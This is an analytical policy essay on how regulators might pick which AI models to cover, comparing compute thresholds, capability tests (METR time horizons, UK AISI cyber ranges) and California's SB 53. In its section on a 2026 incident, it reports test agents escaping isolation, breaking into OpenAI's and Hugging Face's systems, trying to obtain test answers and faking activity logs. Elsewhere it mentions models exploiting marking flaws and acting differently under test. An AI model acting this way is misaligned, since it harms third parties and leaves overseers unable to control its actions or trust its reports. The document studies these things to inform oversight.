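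Safeguards then determine how much of the danger turns into harm. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, check conversations for misuse, and limit who can use the most sensitive abilities. Suppose two models are equally able to help with a serious cyberattack. One runs only on its developer's computers and receives 1,000 requests for such help a year. Its safeguards stop 99% of them, so 10 succeed. Anyone can download the other model, and users have removed its safeguards. It receives only 100 such requests a year, but all of them succeed. Both models may have the same training compute, which does not change when a developer adds a safeguard or a user removes one.

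## 2024 to 2026: Whether forecasts and capability tests give regulators a better measure

A regulator who doesn't trust training compute as a measure of capability can try to estimate directly what a model can do, by forecasting its abilities before training or testing them afterwards. These estimates are AI's closest counterpart to banks' internal risk models. They use information that a crude measure leaves out, but errors in the estimates also affect any rule based on them.

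### Predicting particular abilities from scale

Scaling laws predict a model's pretraining loss fairly well from its training compute, but predicting what the model will be able to do is harder. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find out why. Within each family, it measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute.

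Researchers first scored models on a set of school science questions by the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. The correlation between score and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the correct answer only with the other options listed, that share fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

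Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict because a forecaster has to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes, as well as that of the correct answer. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The correct answer's probability has tripled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model picks the wrong option.

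Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula based on pretraining loss. On the other 28, performance jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse, or showed no clear trend. Small details of the set-up also affected the results. Two research teams had both used ten of the tasks, and their trends differed noticeably on three. On a test of common sense, one team's models improved steadily, while the other's, which had fewer answers to choose from, got better and then worse.

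Both studies used models far smaller than those regulators worry about. The 39% figure covers only tasks that fit one kind of formula, and some of the other tasks also improve with scale, but less predictably. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, reports that better scoring methods reduce the irregularity without removing it. It also cites evidence that pretraining loss predicts performance well if the pretraining data stay the same. A regulator comparing rival companies cannot hold the data constant, as a developer can in its own experiments. Training after pretraining adds more variation.

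Overall scores can follow smooth trends even when performance on individual tasks is hard to forecast, because errors partly cancel out in the average. If a forecaster is typically wrong by 10 points on each of 50 tasks, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average will typically be wrong by only 10 ÷ √50, or about 1.4 points. Averaging does not help a regulator worried about a few dangerous abilities. Even with a perfect forecast of next year's overall score, the regulator would still have to guess whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen.

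### METR's time horizons and the forecasting record

METR measures ability in units that outsiders can understand. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs each model six times on every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to how long the task takes a person:

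ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time in minutes that a human needs for the task, and *α* and *β* are numbers estimated for each model. The model's time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, which equals 2 to the power *α* ÷ *β*. With *α* = 3 and *β* = 0.6, the horizon is 32 minutes. The same model would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of only about six minutes.

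METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which puts OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

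People who follow these figures closely have had trouble predicting them. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back on an argument that models might reach a horizon of 8 hours by that month. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. In January 2026 METR's Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. Seven weeks later Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, so Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

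METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's first forecast and far below the second, but it doesn't show which forecast was better, because METR had changed the tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from its pace of about tenfold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means growth of about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not happened by November.

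These few forecasts are not a fair sample, because people are more likely to write about their surprises. But the errors went in both directions, so a regulator couldn't correct for them by always assuming faster progress. The assumed rate of progress makes a large difference even over a single year. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 27 hours would grow to about 270 in a year, while with the older doubling time of about seven months it would grow to about 90.

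### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

METR's first difficulty was that its tasks became too easy to measure the newest models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. A later, larger set had only 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 therefore had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

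Timing long tasks is also expensive, because it means paying several experts to spend days on each one. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relied on an expert's figure instead of a set of valid timings for 29% of its 228 tasks. They also found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI models. Tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard, so a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

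*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of the human task times. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A plausible systematic error in the human times would make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be about 4 or 23 hours. This is a problem for regulators because a legal threshold would apply to a model's horizon, while the trend would matter only for revising the threshold.

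METR has begun to add open-ended tasks whose answers no program can check. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are closer to real research, but people have to mark them, which is slower and more subjective than automatic checking.

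A horizon is also an average over many tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon alone would not have been enough to predict which tasks fell into each group.

### Cyber ranges from April to December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tries to measure more directly how well they can carry out cyberattacks. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into and take over. Its first two were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

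No model had completed either range before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones that month in 3 of 10 attempts but failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model had completed both by May.

AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

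| Range | Model | Reported | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
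| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The results do not show what the public can do with these models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. The network also had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

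A range scored only as pass or fail is most informative during the short time when some models pass and others fail. Before then, the results don't show which models are close to passing, and once every model passes, they can't be used to rank them. Counting completed steps helps with the first problem. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones before any model had finished it, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April.

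If a law passed in March 2026 had placed extra duties on any model that could finish the test The Last Ones, it would have covered no known model at first, at least two by May, and probably every leading model soon afterwards. California reviews the definitions in its AI law once a year, which would be too slow for a threshold tied to a test like this.

AISI also had trouble forecasting. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded even that trend.

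### How much a score depends on the test

One large source of error is how much computation the tester allows. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on the first two ranges, found that performance kept rising with the number of tokens and showed no sign of levelling off. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives figures for several kinds of test:

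| Test | Tokens allowed per task | Change in result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, best models | 2.5 million → 50 million | 80% horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million → 50 million | 80% horizon rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Software engineering | 1 million → 10 million | Performance rises by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million → 5 million | Performance rises by about 22% |
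| Health questions | Beyond the usual limit | No further gain |

The token limit affects the trend in cyber horizons as well as their level, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

Testers must also choose the instructions and the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. AISI uses a simple scaffold for its cyber horizons and says this understates what models can do. It keeps the scaffold and the low token limit so that results are comparable over time. Without a token limit, the leading models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

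Running a test only a few times adds random error. A model that succeeds at an attack 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten test runs, yet an attacker who can try 50 times will almost certainly succeed. A result of 3 successes in 10 runs is compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%. The improvement from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be due to chance, although the newer version's success at Cooling Tower suggests a real gain.

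Developers run many of the tests on their own models, and a company has little reason to search hard for dangers that would force it to delay a release. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test than they do in ordinary use.

Some errors make models look more capable than they are. A model can get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the marking program, so METR has people check suspicious runs. Test tasks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark figures by converting scores from Epoch's capability index. The conversion may explain part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of a gap that large.

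### How companies turn test results into safeguards

Most leading developers use tests like these to decide which safeguards a model needs. Their safety frameworks generally work in four steps:

1. The company describes in advance an ability it considers dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.
2. It tests each new model for that ability.
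3. It decides from the results whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. If so, the company applies a higher tier of safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft or tighter limits on who can use the model.

The third step requires a lot of judgement. A company might start its higher tier at a cyber horizon of eight hours. By AISI's figures, the best models would fall well below that line if limited to 2.5 million tokens and well above it if allowed 50 million. The company would also have to decide how many successes are enough, how much ability its testers may have missed, and how well a simulated network represents a real one. Unlike banks under Basel II, AI companies have no common formula for turning their estimates into requirements.

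Outside testers can check some of these decisions. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at its launch in November 2026, and AISI said its Zero Energy results supported that rating. The check would have been more valuable if OpenAI had rated the model lower, since a company gains more from underrating a model than from overrating it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that developers can assign tiers quickly but without independent verification, and recommend that an outside body certify the tiers.

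Even outsiders with unusual access may be unable to publish their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its measurements.

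### Why regulators might use the tests anyway

Despite these errors, a capability test measures something close to what regulators care about. A test of whether a model can break into a network bears directly on the danger of cyberattack, and it works the same way whether the developer trained the model with 10²⁴ operations or 10²⁷. It could therefore catch a model like DeepSeek-V3, or the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, if they had that ability. Testers can also repeat it when a developer updates a model or users find a better way to run it. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved a cyber range that the earlier one had failed, and a regulator who looked only at the model's name or approximate training compute would probably have missed the change.

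Testers can also reduce many of the errors. If a model's true success rate is 30%, the standard error after 10 runs is about 14 percentage points, and 40 runs would halve it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the 30 extra runs would cost about $5,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. AISI now tests models at several token limits to see whether performance is still rising when the test stops. New tests are harder to produce, because they take months of skilled work and may stay useful for less time than they took to build.

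Low token limits and simple scaffolds hide a model's ability, so success on a capability test is usually stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a hardened network in 12 runs out of 12 clearly has some dangerous skill, even if a defended company would be a harder target. A model that fails may only have needed more tokens. A regulator could impose duties as soon as a model succeeds, but require much more evidence before accepting a failure as a reason to lift them.

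### Test errors and the errors of banks' models

Banks' internal models can also be wrong by large factors. In the 2014 simulation by Aikman and colleagues, capital based on five years of defaults was too small ten times as often as intended. AISI's sevenfold change in measured horizon is similar in size, although the two figures measure different things.

Banks are much more likely to discover such errors. If a bank expects 100 of its 10,000 borrowers to default in an ordinary year and 200 do, its estimate was almost certainly too low. A supervisor can also compare the estimate with defaults in earlier recessions. AI developers have few recorded harms against which to check their estimates. If a developer puts the chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe at one in a thousand a year, several years without a catastrophe would do little to rule out a true figure of one in fifty.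 The Frontier Model Forum gives the lack of historical data as one reason companies set thresholds for capability and rarely for risk itself.

Evaluators have one advantage over banks in that they can repeat a test as often as they like, while nobody can rerun a recession. Repetition reduces the variance of a score but not the bias caused by differences between the test and the real world. With enough runs, AISI could measure almost exactly how often a model defeats Zero Energy and still not know how often it would defeat a real company with a security team watching.

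Banks and developers can both gain from a low estimate, but a developer in California doesn't need a supervisor to approve its tests. It can stop each test early and get a low score without falsifying anything.

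## 2026: A missed incident and the dispute over where to draw the line

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. SB 53, which took effect at the start of the year, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But on 10 August a state official told legislators that the law had not required a report on the break-in.

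The incident is evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold only if the models used too little training compute for the law to apply. If the law's definition of a reportable incident excluded the hack, a lower compute threshold would not have made it reportable.

### Why the law did not cover the hack

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations, with safeguards reduced so that testers could see their capabilities. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the agents were trying to get the test answers and that they faked parts of their activity logs.

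SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's parameters without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

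The first and third kinds require a death or injury. The second can include a cyberattack, but only one that meets the law's threshold for catastrophe, such as more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth comes closest to fitting, because the agents tampered with their logs and a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself. The state would still have had to show that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk.

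Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He could have meant the compute threshold or the definition. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This suggests he meant the definition, because the statement concerns the kind of incident and not the size of the model.

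California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, is stronger evidence. It asks for a new definition of critical safety incident that would cover the incidents recently reported from "large frontier developers", which by definition already meet SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds. The gap it addresses is therefore in what counts as an incident, since the law already covers these companies.

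OpenAI took a similar view in August, when it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. It did not ask for a lower compute threshold.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the incident. Both bills set the compute threshold at 10²⁶. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency change that threshold, but only from 2027. If Wiener is right, the bill would therefore have covered the incident through its other provisions.

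The compute threshold could still have been a second obstacle. SB 53's definition covers incidents with frontier models, so the model behind an incident must itself have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if its developer has trained a larger one. Developers rarely publish their models' training compute, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models turned out to be below the threshold. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

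On balance, the evidence clearly suggests that the hack went unreported because of the definition. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would not by itself have made the hack reportable, so the incident is not evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold.

### Redefining a reportable incident

Excluding evaluations was reasonable for tests that stay inside the laboratory. Testers try to provoke deception, and a law that required a report each time they succeeded would overwhelm the state with false alarms. The Hugging Face agents, however, left the test environment and attacked a real company. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

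OpenAI proposed a narrow addition that would count conduct as a serious incident if it could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research infrastructure, since OpenAI is not a third party. An agent that takes over its developer's internal systems may be a more important warning than one that steals a file from someone else. The executive order's wording, "a range of loss-of-control incidents", is broad enough to cover both kinds of incident.

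The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to study that change and three others:

1. Large developers would have independent verification organisations working inside their laboratories to carry out audits and evaluations.
2. An independent body would check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file.
3. Frontier models would need a "kill switch", which an outside body would test regularly.

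The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and went further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

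None of these recommendations would change the 10²⁶ threshold. But the summary says the baseline standards should apply to "all AI companies". If the legislature takes that literally, the standards will need no compute threshold, and small firms will have to meet them too. Otherwise, it will have to decide which companies to cover. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations.

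In addition to the state's new legislation, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed it for more details about its models' security, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Such an investigation can obtain information once the public knows about an incident, but it can't replace a duty to report incidents that the public hasn't heard of.

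### What the yearly review can change

To keep up with the technology, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review could lead to a lower compute threshold or a different revenue threshold, but it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which left out the Hugging Face hack.

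The Department must take five things into account:

1. Thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes.
2. The views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply.
4. How simple it is to work out who is covered.
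5. Whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three favour compute and revenue over capability tests, but do not help much in choosing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, because a developer can calculate its position relative to either number equally early and easily.

The review's stated purpose is more helpful, since the definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The current definition misses some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 because they fell below 10²⁶. The Department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June, before the Hugging Face incident became public and six months before Anthropic's disclosure, but the law also requires it to assess recent evidence.

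The legislature had considered a faster way to change the thresholds. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee's later analysis lists the removal of that power among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. As a result, any change the Department recommends now needs a new law. The bill's author also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

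### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that would apply only to large developers. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to a 10²⁵ threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that it was about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, so it would reach developers of much less capable systems. Compliance costs would be harder for smaller firms to bear than for well-funded laboratories, giving the laboratories an advantage.

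This is a serious objection to a bare threshold of 10²⁵. On Heim and Koessler's estimates, a training run of that size would now cost a little over $3 million, which many start-ups could afford. If a rule required each of them to write a safety framework and hire an auditor, complying could cost more than the training run.

Anthropic's size condition largely answers Sacks's concern that regulation would give large companies an advantage. If "large" means what it means in SB 53, a start-up with $30 million in revenue would have no duties under the new threshold, however much compute it used, while its large rivals would bear the costs of complying. California's existing definitions also protect a small firm that adapts a large company's model. The compute of the original training run counts towards the model's total, but a firm is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends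 to use, enough compute to meet the threshold.

Part of the objection still holds. A company that is large for other reasons, such as a retailer, might train a modest model and face rules meant for leading laboratories. A firm with revenue just under the limit would face a jump in costs when it grew past it. Opponents also have some reason to worry that a later legislature might remove the size condition, which would end the protection.

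The claim about capability is weaker. The frontier Claude models below 10²⁶ used less than ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold, so a 100-fold gap does not hold across the whole frontier. Lowering the threshold tenfold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, would only about double the number of models above it at the end of 2028, according to the median forecasts.

The size condition exempts small developers even when their models are dangerous. It should appeal to people who worry mainly about burdening start-ups, but those more concerned about missing dangerous models should want a second way to reach these developers.

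### Companies, capabilities and designation

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that the law should regulate frontier companies instead of individual models, and that regulators could identify those companies by their spending on AI research and development. Ball has since joined OpenAI. The Hugging Face incident fits their argument well. The danger came from how a company ran many agents inside its own systems before any release, and a regulator can learn little about that from a count of one model's operations. A leading laboratory would also find it hard to stay below a spending threshold. Anthropic, for example, spends an estimated several billion dollars a quarter on compute, even though most of its 2026 models were below 10²⁶ operations.

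Revenue is a worse measure of size than spending for this purpose, because a start-up can raise a billion dollars and train a very large model before it sells anything. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, dealt with this by using several measures of scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and training compute above 10²⁶. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) explains that, to be covered, a company would also have to control an AI system above a capability threshold set by a new state commission.

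Three bills in Congress also focus on capability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release. The bills would rely heavily on tests whose results depend on token limits and scaffolds, so the regulator would need the staff and access to run them well.

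Regulators can also designate individual models or developers, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. A regulator with this power could cover an efficient model or a small developer without lowering the threshold for everyone else. But the regulator first has to learn that the model is dangerous, and a developer below the threshold may have no duty to report it.

| What triggers the duties | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Likely errors |
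|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Partly, from chip use | Misses efficient models |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Mostly | Often, from accounts | Misses small developers and covers harmless models at large ones |
| Capability test | No | Yes, with access to the model | Misses abilities that a weak test fails to bring out |
| Designation | No | Yes, if the regulator publishes its reasons | Misses dangers the regulator has not heard about |

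The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as a design decision that California still faces. Lawmakers can combine the options.

### A decision tree with three questions

The fast-and-frugal tree for banks combined a few indicators without giving them weights. A similar tree for AI could use the developer's size, training compute and a capability test:

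```
1. Did the developer have more than $500 million in
   revenue last year?
   |-- no: NO FLAG
   |-- yes
       2. Did training take more than 10²⁵ FLOP?
          |-- no: NO FLAG
          |-- yes
              3. Does a capability test find a dangerous
                 ability?
                 |-- yes: RED FLAG
                 |-- no: NO FLAG
```

Suppose that a red flag obliges the developer to add safeguards, and that the test always gives the right answer. Four imaginary models then get these results from the tree and from a single threshold of 10²⁶:

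| Model | Developer's revenue | Training compute | Dangerous? | 10²⁶ threshold | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Red flag | Red flag |
| B | $20 billion | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Miss | Red flag |
| C | $2 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | False alarm | No flag |
| D | $30 million | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Red flag | Miss |

The single threshold makes two errors. It misses B, which an efficient laboratory trained with less compute, and wrongly flags C, a large model with no dangerous abilities. The tree classifies both correctly, and its only error is missing D. D's developer has little revenue, so the tree exempts D at the first question and nobody ever tests it.

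A more cautious regulator could change the order and first flag every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Of the remaining models, those from large developers would be tested, and flagged if the test finds a dangerous ability. This version catches A, B and D but gives a false alarm for C. It also catches every model that the present threshold catches, but it requires large developers to test all their smaller models.

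The first tree misses D, while the second raises a false alarm on C. If safeguards for C would cost $20 million, and safeguards for D would prevent expected harm of more than $20 million after their own cost, the second tree is better. Neither tree flags a dangerous model that a small developer trains with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps by distilling a larger one. Only designation, or a rule that required tests regardless of size, could cover it.

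A different set of four models could make either rule look better. The test will also give wrong results in practice. If testers stopped B's evaluation too early and found nothing, the tree and its more cautious version would also miss B.

### How the best threshold depends on the duty

The best place for a compute threshold depends on how many dangerous models lie below it and what each error costs. Suppose there are 260 models with more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 20 of them are dangerous:

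| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Dangerous models | Models per dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 150 | 1 | 150 |

Each step down catches fewer dangerous models and covers many more harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to include another row is worthwhile if

harm prevented per dangerous model ÷ cost of the duty per model > models per dangerous one.

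Suppose a report costs a developer $100,000 and, when the model is dangerous, prevents $5 million of expected harm by warning the government. The benefit is 50 times the cost, so the threshold for reporting should include the third row but not the fourth. Safeguards that cost $20 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm do far more good than a report, but their benefit is only 10 times their cost, so the threshold for safeguards should stop at the second row.

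The total costs confirm this. They are the covered developers' spending on the duty plus the harm it would have prevented had it covered the dangerous models it misses.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Misses | False alarms | Total cost with reports | Total cost with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10 | 10 | $52 million | $2.4 billion |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 | 34 | $25 million | $1.8 billion |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 91 | $16 million | $2.4 billion |
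| 3 × 10²⁴ | 0 | 240 | $26 million | $5.2 billion |

The best threshold is 10²⁵ for reports and 3 × 10²⁵ for safeguards. It also depends on how much harm results from missing a dangerous model. The best threshold for safeguards would rise to 10²⁶ if they prevented only $80 million of harm per dangerous model, and fall to 10²⁵ if they prevented $500 million.

A regulator knows roughly what a duty costs but has little idea how many models are dangerous or how much harm the duty would prevent, so it cannot use this calculation to find the right number for either threshold. It can be more confident about their order. If a dollar spent on reporting a dangerous model prevents more harm than a dollar spent on safeguards for it, the reporting threshold should never be higher than the safeguard threshold for the same models. This condition may not hold, because a report prevents no harm unless someone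 acts on it. The shutdown power recommended in November would make reports more valuable by giving the state a way to act on them.

This is also a reason to be careful about using one threshold for every duty. Anthropic's 10²⁵ is fairly easy to defend for SB 53's present duties, which are mostly publishing and reporting. If California adds on-site auditors and verified kill switches, each false alarm will be more burdensome, and a threshold that suits reporting may be too low for the new requirements.

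A duty to report incidents is even less of a burden for most developers, because one whose models cause no incidents has nothing to report. The duty could therefore have a very low threshold or apply to every developer. OpenAI's proposal would still require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation, and the state would have to sort important reports from trivial ones. But a narrow definition of an incident can keep trivial reports out without exempting small developers, provided that it still includes an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company.
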